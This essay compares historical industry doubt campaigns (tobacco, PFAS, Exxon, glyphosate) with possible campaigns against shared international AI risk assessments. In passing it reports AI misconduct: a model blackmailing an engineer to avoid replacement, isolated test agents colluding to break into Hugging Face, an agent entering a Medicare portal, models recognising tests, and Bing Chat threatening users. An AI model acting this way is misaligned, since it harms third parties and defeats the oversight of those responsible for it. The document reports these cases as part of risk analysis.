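# Organized doubt campaigns against scientific risk assessments, and whether they could undermine shared AI risk assessments

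## Risk assessments and organized doubt

A doubt campaign is an organized and funded effort to make a scientific risk assessment look less certain than it is. Tobacco companies ran the best-documented one. Lead, chemical and fossil-fuel companies ran others, sometimes with the same public relations firms, and together these campaigns delayed regulation for decades. Governments now have two expert assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), each written for many countries, and government action based on them could cost some very rich companies a lot of money. Whether a similar campaign could undermine these assessments depends on how doubt campaigns work, and explaining that requires a few definitions.

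### Assessment and decision

A risk assessment is an expert judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. Experts make it before, and separately from, the decision about what to do. For a chemical, toxicologists usually follow four steps, which a committee of the US National Research Council set out in 1983. They ask whether the chemical can cause harm, how the harm increases with the dose, how much of the chemical people take in, and how large the resulting risk is for a given population. A minister deciding whether to ban the chemical must also weigh what a ban would cost, who would pay, and how much risk the public will accept. Two ministers can therefore reach different but defensible decisions from the same assessment.

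This division between assessment and decision explains much about doubt campaigns. A company that wants to keep selling a harmful product could contest the decision openly by arguing that the jobs are worth the deaths, but few have wanted to. Attacking the assessment is easier, because a dispute about evidence sounds scientific and the decision can be delayed while the evidence seems unsettled.

An assessment body, meaning the panel or agency that writes a risk assessment, seldom runs experiments. Its members read the published studies, judge how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree, argue over drafts, and write down what nearly all of them can accept. A scientific consensus is a conclusion that nearly all the relevant experts accept on the evidence, and it may include an agreed range of uncertainty. The standard example of an assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on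 Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the UN. In 2021 the IPCC called it unequivocal that humans have warmed the planet. It also estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. Climate scientists agree on that range, but someone could still mislead people by quoting how wide it is and leaving out its lower end.

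### Doubt with a purpose

Scientists routinely question each other's work, so doubt alone doesn't show that anyone manufactured it. Manufactured doubt is spread to serve an interest or a cause rather than to improve understanding. The opposite accusation, manufactured alarm, is that someone deliberately exaggerates a risk for similar reasons. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) defines manufactured doubt more narrowly, as knowingly distorting "knowable facts and empirical evidence" to serve an agenda, often for financial gain.

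Organized doubt differs from ordinary scepticism in its purpose. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (de Camargo, 2026) takes two marks of bad faith from earlier scholars. Campaigners do research whose result is fixed in advance, and they criticize in order to prolong the appearance of dissent instead of helping the field to converge. A campaigner who gets the study he asked for asks for another, where a sceptic would change his mind or explain what is still missing.

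From the outside, these two can look the same for years. De Camargo acknowledges that intentions are hard to establish, but says internal documents have proved them in particular cases. The motive is not always money. Under President Thabo Mbeki, South Africa delayed antiretroviral treatment for AIDS, relying on scientists who had credentials but no expertise in the subject, and an estimated 300,000 people died as a result. Sellers of "natural" remedies played a part, but the pharmaceutical industry had the opposite interest, and de Camargo thinks Mbeki's supposed anti-colonial agenda may have mattered more.

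The most famous of the internal documents is "Smoking and Health Proposal", a 1969 memo from the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. It treated the link between smoking and disease as a marketing problem, in which the customer was the general public, the competition was the facts people already knew about smoking, and the product was uncertainty: "Doubt is our product." The memo did not suggest proving that cigarettes were safe, and it admitted that the company had no information to support a claim that they were good for anyone. It proposed establishing a controversy in the public's mind, which required the company only to keep the argument going, not to win it. The reasoning was that officials would put little effort into a crusade against cigarettes without public support.

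The method was older than the memo, and it outlived it:

- From the 1920s the makers of tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, defended it as safe in everyday use, and the United States banned it for road vehicles only in 1996.
- In December 1953 tobacco executives met the public relations man John Hill at the Plaza Hotel in New York, and weeks later they published *A Frank Statement*, an advertisement that cast doubt on the studies tying smoking to cancer.
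- From the 1960s 3M and DuPont gathered evidence that PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, were toxic, and regulators saw little of it until around 2000.
- After two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, DuPont and other makers disputed the science for more than a decade.
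- From the late 1980s oil and coal companies paid for groups that told the public the science of global warming was unsettled.

### Two catalogues of tactics

Goldberg and Vandenberg compared five organizations to find out what such campaigns have in common. The first was the tobacco industry, and the second was the coal industry, which fought compensation claims from miners with black lung disease. The third was the sugar industry, which steered the blame for chronic disease towards dietary fat. The fourth was Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine and attacked a scientist whose research showed that atrazine disrupted the hormones of aquatic animals. The last was the Marshall Institute, a conservative American think tank of Cold War physicists, together with the scientists around it who played down global warming.

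From books, journal articles, journalism and legal evidence they drew up a list of 28 tactics. All five organizations used five of them:

- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting reputable people to defend the organization's version
- misrepresenting data
- using hyperbolic or absolutist language, such as the label "junk science"
- influencing government agencies or laws

Goldberg and Vandenberg explain this partly by audience. A campaign may need to reach scientists, officials, the courts or the general public, and different tactics mislead each of them. Attacks on a study's design are aimed at scientists, because following them takes some training. Eminent supporters, misrepresented data and strong language work on everybody. Goldberg and Vandenberg also distinguish the manufacturers of doubt from its perpetuators. The perpetuators are journalists, officials and ordinary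 people who pass the doubt on, often without knowing where it came from, and they need not be part of the campaign.

Goldberg and Vandenberg also call the five shared tactics the most effective, but their evidence doesn't show this, because they recorded which organizations used each tactic without measuring whether it worked. They also had no comparison group of organizations that argued in good faith, and such organizations criticise study designs, recruit famous supporters and lobby governments too. They acknowledge that health advocates sometimes exaggerate and that some of the 28 tactics have legitimate uses, so anyone judging a new case has to weigh how many tactics an organization uses and how damning each one is. Suppressing results, for example, counts for more than hosting a one-sided conference. They add that building their cases would have been hard without documents from lawsuits,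 so these tactics may be harder to document in industries whose files no court has opened.

For *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) reviewed the literature instead of choosing cases. They coded 68 texts on corporate influence over science line by line and found such influence in eight sectors: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco. They sorted what these companies did into 5 broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific practices. In the five broad strategies, companies skew which research gets done and published, skew how people interpret it, amplify the findings they like, reshape the rules by which policymakers use evidence, and manufacture trust in themselves, partly by hiding their own involvement.

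Every sector used at least four of the five broad strategies. Of the 19 narrower strategies, gambling companies used 10, fossil-fuel companies 17, chemical companies 18 and tobacco companies all 19. This ranking may partly reflect how much is known about each industry, because Legg and colleagues could count only the strategies they found evidence for, and researchers know the most about the internal workings of the tobacco industry.

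The two schemes overlap heavily but have different uses. Goldberg and Vandenberg's is a checklist for examining a suspect organization. Legg and colleagues follow a finding from the laboratory to the regulator, and so they give full weight to a tactic the checklist covers only briefly. Companies have tried to change the standards of evidence so that inconvenient studies no longer count. Legg and colleagues also cover more than doubt, including research that may be sound but that a company funds because its subject is harmless to the company. However, they study only corporations. They treat think tanks as hired messengers, so their model has no proper place for governments or for groups with their own motives. The model also needs more testing. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* applies it to a foundation that Philip Morris International funded,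 and calls for further tests.

### The two shared AI risk assessments

A shared AI risk assessment is one that experts write to give many governments a common factual basis. The older of two such assessments is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. A team of more than 30 writes the report, and over 100 experts contributed in some way. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the UN.

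Bengio and colleagues cover only "emerging risks" from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write, code and answer questions on almost anything. They state several findings firmly, based on evidence published before December 2025. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers use AI in their cyber operations. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Technical safeguards have improved, but users can still sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

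Bengio and colleagues also specify where they are uncertain. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, but it remains hard to judge how much material obstacles still prevent novices from doing so. Economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way back, but were improving in the relevant areas. They find it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

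The other assessment is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, launched on 1 July 2026. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025. Its 40 members, among them two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, serve in a personal capacity, with Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They cover far more topics than the Safety Report, including schools, farming, children's rights and minority languages, but their mandate rules out military AI. The report's central warning, according to the UN's web page for it, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The members write that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, will not violate instructions, and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. They say the gap between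 capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

They also list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is the effect on jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. Another is the misuse of biology and chemistry by non-state groups. AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but the actual extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood". The whole text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Unlike the IPCC, neither executive summary grades its findings on a fixed probability scale.

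All this makes AI a harder case than cigarettes. By 1969 the link between smoking and lung cancer was settled, and a company that called it open was misleading people. But a company spokesman who says today that nobody knows how much AI would help a bioterrorist is roughly repeating the UN panel. Manufactured doubt in Goldberg and Vandenberg's sense requires knowable facts to misrepresent. In the AI assessments these are narrower findings, such as that models can sometimes recognize a test or that agents have violated their instructions. A campaign could dispute those findings, or it could present the admitted uncertainty about bioweapons and jobs as if it applied to everything else in the assessments.

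Such a campaign would benefit if governments waited to act. Waiting is tempting because of what both sources call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt rules that do not work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, that evidence may come too late.

Honest critics also have grounds for objection. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel commits to being "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Yet the panel's members write that agentic AI "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. These statements go at least halfway to recommending policy, in a document that is supposed only to assess risks. Damage to Bengio's reputation would also hurt both projects, since he chairs one and co-chairs the other.

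The tactics in the two catalogues fall into five types, listed here roughly in the order a finding moves from the laboratory to the law: withholding findings, funding research, attacking scientists and their work, raising the standard of proof, and spreading doubt.

| Operation | What the campaigner does | In Legg and colleagues | In Goldberg and Vandenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Keeps damaging findings from regulators and the public | Covert "risky" research; suppressed publication; legal shields for files | Suppress incriminating information |
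| Fund | Pays for research that keeps the question open | "Safe" research; control over study design | Blame other causes; contribute misleading literature |
| Attack | Discredits the studies, their authors or the assessment body | Re-analysis of raw data; attacks on science and scientists | Attack study design; attack opponents |
| Raise the bar | Demands a standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be before a government acts) that the evidence cannot meet | Industry-friendly criteria for proof, and rules that embed them | Define how to measure outcomes; inappropriately question causality |
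| Spread | Sends the message through voices that seem independent, including front groups, which hide whose interest they serve | Contracted messengers; press coverage; concealed involvement | Recruit reputable individuals; obscure involvement; appeal to mass media |

Withholding evidence comes first because an assessment body can judge only what it receives. The United Nations panel reports that the information government experts receive on the safety of the most advanced AI models is primarily testing data that developers choose to share.

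## Withholding what the company knows

In the summer of 1963, a committee of experts was preparing the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health, and the tobacco company Brown & Williamson had research that the committee lacked. Its British parent company had paid scientists at the Battelle institute in Geneva to study how nicotine acts on the body. That July, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote in an internal memo that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The company decided not to give the Battelle research to the committee, whose report of January 1964 called smoking a habit and not an addiction. No Surgeon General's report called nicotine addictive until 1988. The public first read Yeaman's memo in 1994, after a leak. That spring, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown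 & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Withholding tends to happen in four steps. A company's own research finds a harm, and lawyers or managers restrict who may see the result. The company then tells the public the opposite, while the experts who write the risk assessment work without the best data. The last step is the most damaging, because honest experts lend their authority to a mistake. It is also the hardest to prove, because it requires showing that the missing data would have changed the assessment. The 1964 committee might have reached the same view even with the Battelle results, since experts at the time based their definition of addiction on intoxicating drugs.

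The makers of PFAS went through all four steps. *The Devil They Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares internal DuPont and 3M papers, released through lawsuits, with published research on the same chemicals. In 1961 DuPont's head of toxicology found that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. By 1970 the company's laboratory had found that C8, a PFAS used in making Teflon, was "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 the laboratory reported that dogs had died two days after a single dose. Around 1980 the companies learned that two of eight pregnant women who had worked with C8 had children with birth defects. Eight pregnancies are too few to prove that C8 was the cause, but they were a reason to investigate and to warn the other workers. Instead, DuPont claimed in an internal memo the next year that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by C8.

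Scientists outside the companies did not publicly establish that PFAS are toxic until the late 1990s. American law already required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency about substantial risks, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to a settlement of about $16.5 million over the agency's claim that the company had failed to do so. Gaber and her colleagues found no sign in this archive that the companies had also paid for favourable studies. Papers from lawsuits are an incomplete record, so the companies may have done that too, but they had little need to when nobody else was studying the chemicals.

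### What Exxon published and what it advertised

Exxon is probably the company most often accused of hiding what it knew, but it fits the four steps less well than DuPont does. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the two companies formed by merging in 1999. The documents included internal papers, scientific publications and 36 "advertorials", which were paid advertisements in *The New York Times* written in the style of opinion columns. Supran and Oreskes recorded whether each document expressed acceptance that global warming is real and caused by humans, doubt about it, both, or neither.

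| Kind of document | Years | Number | Number taking a position | Share of those that accept human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1977–1995 | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Eighty-one percent of the advertorials that took a position expressed only doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil claimed that scientists still did not know what part man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming the planet, although the IPCC had reported a discernible human influence on the climate two years earlier. In another, from 2000, ExxonMobil printed a reconstruction of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea under the title "Unsettled Science". Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who made the reconstruction, called this use of it "very misleading",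 because one part of the Atlantic does not represent the whole planet.

The 80% figure for internal papers depends on what counts as fair doubt. Supran and Oreskes excused doubt that the planet was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt about the human cause in documents from 1995 or earlier, the years in which the IPCC first reached each conclusion. All but two of the internal papers predate the 1990 IPCC report. If those doubts are counted, 61% of the internal papers that took a position expressed both acceptance and doubt of human-caused warming, 17% expressed only acceptance and 22% only doubt.

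The mixed figure is closer to what Exxon's scientists wrote. In a 1982 briefing they told managers that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, and that their best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. Both statements were reasonable in 1982. The advertorials included the uncertainty but left out the estimate.

ExxonMobil's scientists kept publishing through the late 1990s and early 2000s, and their papers contradicted the company's advertorials from the same years. Its principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, helped write the IPCC's 2001 report. The scientists' later papers matter because most of the internal papers are older than the advertorials, and the company could have changed its mind in between.

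For this reason Supran and Oreskes conclude that Exxon contributed to climate science and did not suppress it. The assessors could read the research, but hardly anyone else did. Half of the company's peer-reviewed papers had been cited 21 times or fewer, while the advertorials had readerships in the millions. By 1988–89, one aim of Exxon's communications plan was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. So a company can mislead the public without hiding its research if the research is too technical for most people and the advertising reaches enough of them.

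### How good Exxon's forecasts were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checks 16 temperature projections from 12 documents dated between 1977 and 2003, seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside work.

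For each projection, Supran and colleagues fitted one straight line to the projected temperatures and another to the temperatures later recorded. They called the projection consistent with reality if the difference between the two slopes fell within a 95% margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. But some of the 16 are high and low versions of the same forecast, and when each graph or table is counted only once, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, which matches, within the margin of error, what independent academic and government models projected.

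A good climate model can still give a bad forecast if people burn more or less fuel than the forecaster assumed. So Supran and colleagues also compared temperature with radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add, in watts per square metre. They scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

implied warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

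Twelve of the 16 projections passed on this measure. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming the temperature would never change. The projections averaged 67%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which brought global warming to wide public attention, scored between 38% and 66% on the plain comparison of temperature with time.

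These scores were calculated in hindsight, so no executive in 1982 could have known them. The best-known graph, from the 1982 briefing, narrowly failed the consistency test, although its skill score was 82%. Exxon marked that briefing as proprietary and circulated it widely among its managers. They had a forecast about as good as anyone's, with a wide margin of error. That is still hard to reconcile with what the company said later. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions, although his own scientists had been making them for more than 20 years.

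### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil usually answers that its understanding of the climate developed along with that of other scientists. Its spokesman Todd Spitler gave the same answer to the 2023 study before it came out, and Michigan Public (2023) noted that he did not address its specifics. He also told Scientific American that Exxon's research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. All this may be true, and Supran and Oreskes largely agree. These points rebut the charge that Exxon hid its science, but not the charge about the advertorials.

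In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, criticized the 2017 study in the journal that had published it. Inside Climate News reported his objections in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. The outlet had published many of the internal papers, so it had a stake in the dispute. Swarup argued that Supran and Oreskes had blamed Exxon for advertorials that Mobil ran before the merger, and that they had examined only a tiny share of the advertorials, from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had picked.

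Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that the sample was small mainly because no more than 4% of the advertorials in *The New York Times* took any position on global warming. They then reviewed 1,448 advertisements, including those Swarup said they had missed, and found the same pattern.

The objection about Mobil was stronger. The 2017 study names the company behind each advertorial, but its percentages pool them all, so a reader could mistake one firm's private knowledge and another's public denial for hypocrisy by a single company. New documents largely resolved this problem. In a 1983 status report, Mobil's staff described the greenhouse effect, gave the same kind of estimates as Exxon, and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's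 climate change communications (1977-2014)'* (2020), also by Supran and Oreskes, adds that Mobil was doing mainstream climate research before the merger while its advertorials challenged that science, and that Exxon had spread doubt too.

ExxonMobil also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the 2017 study, and filed her review in a Texas court. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she accused the study's authors of bias, partly because one of them had announced his view of the company on Twitter in 2015. Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* reports that she also objected that the documents were not selected objectively, or consistently across the different kinds, and that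 the study had no data on how the public received the advertorials.

Neuendorf disclosed her payment, and Supran and Oreskes disclosed that the Rockefeller Family Fund had supported their study. Neither fact settles who is right. Neuendorf has a point about how the internal papers were selected. They became public through journalists, an archive and ExxonMobil itself, not through a random sample of the company's files. The 80% therefore describes 20 surviving papers and may not describe what Exxon's managers usually read. But the comparison between the advertorials and the peer-reviewed papers doesn't depend on leaks, because most of those papers came from a list that ExxonMobil published in its own defence. Neuendorf is also right that the study did not measure anyone's beliefs. It shows that the company made misleading statements to millions of readers, but not how many believed them.

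### What AI companies know

University scientists could build climate models as good as Exxon's, so the IPCC would have learned about global warming even if Exxon had kept all its research secret. Experts on AI risk are in a weaker position, closer to that of the regulators who knew nothing about C8. Only the developer of one of the most advanced ("frontier") models has its full training records, unreleased versions, complete internal test results and logs of customer use.

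Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that selective disclosure already biases the evidence. Until about 2020, the code and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available, but developers have since become more selective about what they share. Their example is Bing Chat, a web assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023, which sometimes deceived or threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had led to them. Nobody was hurt, and users had already made the behaviour public, but an explanation of its causes might have helped other researchers prevent it in a more capable system.

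Bing Chat is a case of silence, which is only part of the pattern. The rest would require someone to have held back an internal finding of harm. Several disputes since 2025 involve accusations of this kind.

The first case concerns AI's effect on jobs. In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading developer it should also build solutions to the problems it studies.

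No suppressed study has come to light, so the dispute so far is about what a research team is for. It matters because both shared AI risk assessments list the effect on jobs among the subjects on which firm conclusions are not yet possible. OpenAI can see how hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, at work and elsewhere. If it held back a damaging analysis of those data, the assessors would report uncertainty about something that people inside OpenAI understood much better.

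The accusations against Meta are more specific, though they concern virtual reality headsets, not AI models. In September 2025 current and former employees gave documents to the US Congress, and two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified in the Senate. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, altered and sometimes blocked research on the safety of children in virtual reality. They said that in one interview in Germany, a teenager told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to the researchers, a manager then ordered them to delete the recording and their notes.

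Meta called this a few examples stitched together into a false story, and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. This could explain the deleted recording, but not why lawyers changed findings, if they did. The number of approved studies does not answer the complaint, which is about what the researchers were free to look for and write down. If the allegations are true, Meta divided the work as Brown & Williamson did, where a lawyer handled the most damaging research.

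The 2026 dispute between OpenAI and Australia was about the company's delay in telling the Australian authorities that one of its agents had gained access to a Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. Delay is less serious than permanent concealment, and a company may need days or weeks to find out what its agent did. But the people responsible for a system cannot protect it from an intrusion they don't know about. An assessment body that publishes once a year can also miss an incident if the news comes a month late.

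### Unfavourable findings that companies publish

AI developers regularly publish bad news about their own products, whereas DuPont never issued a brochure about the dogs. With most major models, developers release a system card, which describes the tests they ran and what they found. Tobacco companies published nothing comparable about nicotine. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that, in a fictional scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

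OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) goes further, because it deals with harm to a real victim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI published its own account and let METR investigate. METR is a third-party evaluator, an organization outside an AI company that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Its findings were unflattering to OpenAI. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

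Still, the order of events limits what the report can prove about OpenAI's openness. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Silence at that point would have been difficult and risky. Disclosing a harm that nobody outside the company has noticed would be a harder test of openness, but outsiders cannot measure how often a company does this because, by definition, they don't know about the harms it leaves undisclosed.

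An AI developer's system card can be accurate in every line and still leave out a test that went badly, and readers have no list of all the tests to compare it with. They usually cannot see how many versions of a test the developer tried before choosing one to report, or how a model performed before the final round of safety training. They also know little about models that a company uses only internally. Disclosure laws, such as California's, now require some reports on safety incidents, but the company still has to recognize an incident and decide that the law covers it.

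AI companies also have a justification for secrecy that DuPont lacked, because a full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital could help the next attacker. Some secrecy is therefore responsible, but outsiders can't distinguish it from self-serving secrecy. A developer could show that its secrecy is responsible by giving assessors the complete results under a duty of confidentiality, along with a list of every test it ran. Without that access, an assessor who reads that a model showed no dangerous ability in testing has to trust the developer's account of which tests it ran and whether it left out any results.

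## Funding research that keeps the question open

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The tobacco executives who met John Hill at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953 needed a response to this evidence. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the strategy they agreed on as fighting science with science.

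The tobacco companies' advertisement, *A Frank Statement*, appeared in January 1954 in over 400 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. In it, the companies promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, a new body that would distribute the money. The committee hired C. C. Little, an eminent geneticist who thought cancer was largely hereditary. A board of respected scientists advised it on grants.

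*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares tobacco money in universities with money from technology companies. Its account of tobacco funding draws on histories based on the tobacco companies' own files. According to this account, the people who controlled the committee's money refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They sought out studies that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. Failing that, they steered money towards the basic biology of cancer. Most of the grants went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

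Much of this work was good science. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who used sound methods and showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work helped the cigarette makers because it gave them another cause to point to, although the danger of asbestos doesn't make cigarettes any safer.

The ordinary grants gave the companies respectability, but their lawyers also ran a separate channel called "special projects". From the 1960s, the lawyers chose the researchers for these grants without the scientific board's review, looking for work that would help in court or before a legislature. Some of the researchers later testified for the industry.

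By 1986 the committee, which had renamed itself the Council for Tobacco Research, could accurately say that it had spent more than $130 million and that its grants had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Jurors at a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had accepted its money.

Documents from later lawsuits leave little doubt about the purpose of this funding, but its effect is harder to establish. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was deeply ingrained, even among doctors and legislators, and that tobacco companies gave a lot of money to politicians. Regulation might have been slow even without the research grants.

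### Reviews of passive smoking

Officials seldom read thousands of papers, so they depend on review articles, which summarize the studies and draw a conclusion. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*. They collected 106 reviews and checked each for authors with ties to the tobacco industry.

| Authors of the review | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
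|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Of the 31 reviews with industry ties, 29 concluded "not harmful", compared with 10 of the other 75. That gives an odds ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the ratio was still 88. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 16 to 477, because only two reviews with industry ties reached the other conclusion, but even a ratio of 16 is very large.

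The comparison doesn't show how the gap arose. The money may have changed what some authors thought, or the companies may have hired people who already thought passive smoking was harmless. Such people existed, since ten reviews were written by people who had no known ties to the companies and also concluded that it was harmless. Either way, an official who judged the risk by counting reviews would have been misled.

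### The glyphosate review

Barnes and Bero could at least find out who had ties to the industry. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), an employee suggested that Monsanto could save money on a new paper by writing it itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

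The journal did nothing for eight years, and the review remained among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate. According to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, New Zealand's health service relied on the review in 2024 guidelines for public health officers as evidence that glyphosate has low acute toxicity. In July 2025 Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who had traced the review's influence, asked the journal to retract it. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, said that nobody had complained to him before. He retracted the review that November because Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write it without credit and it relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed.

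In the passages that Nestle (2026) reproduces, he wrote cautiously that the authors "may have received financial compensation from Monsanto". The email was one employee's recollection about fifteen years after the event. Williams, the only author still alive, did not answer the journal, and in 2017 his college said it had found "no evidence" that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the review's acknowledgments made Monsanto's role clear by thanking its scientists for "significant contributions", but readers cannot tell from those words whether the scientists wrote the text.

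In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) call for the retraction to be reversed. The 66 signatories include many academics, and people from Dow and consulting firms that work for industry. They argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error, and that Williams, Kroes and Munro could not have used the missing studies because those belonged to Monsanto's competitors. Later reviewers who did have those studies reached the same conclusion. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that its own assessment would have been the same even if the review had been ghostwritten.

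These are good reasons to think the review's conclusion may have been right, but they are weaker evidence that independent scientists agreed with it. Borgert and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by four "independent expert panels", but Williams was its first author too. That paper and two of his other glyphosate papers received corrections in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto. Helmut Greim, the first author of another supporting review, is one of the 66 signatories.

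Scientists still disagree about glyphosate. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", while the main regulators consider it safe when used as directed. The retraction does not change the underlying data. The US Environmental Protection Agency said that its updated assessment would not rely on the retracted article, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). Ghostwriting is harmful because an assessor who sees the company and three outside experts agree thinks four parties have looked at the evidence, when only one may have done so.

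### Misleading people with accurate studies

Ghostwriting requires lying about who wrote a paper. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer simulation to find out how much a campaigner can achieve without lying.

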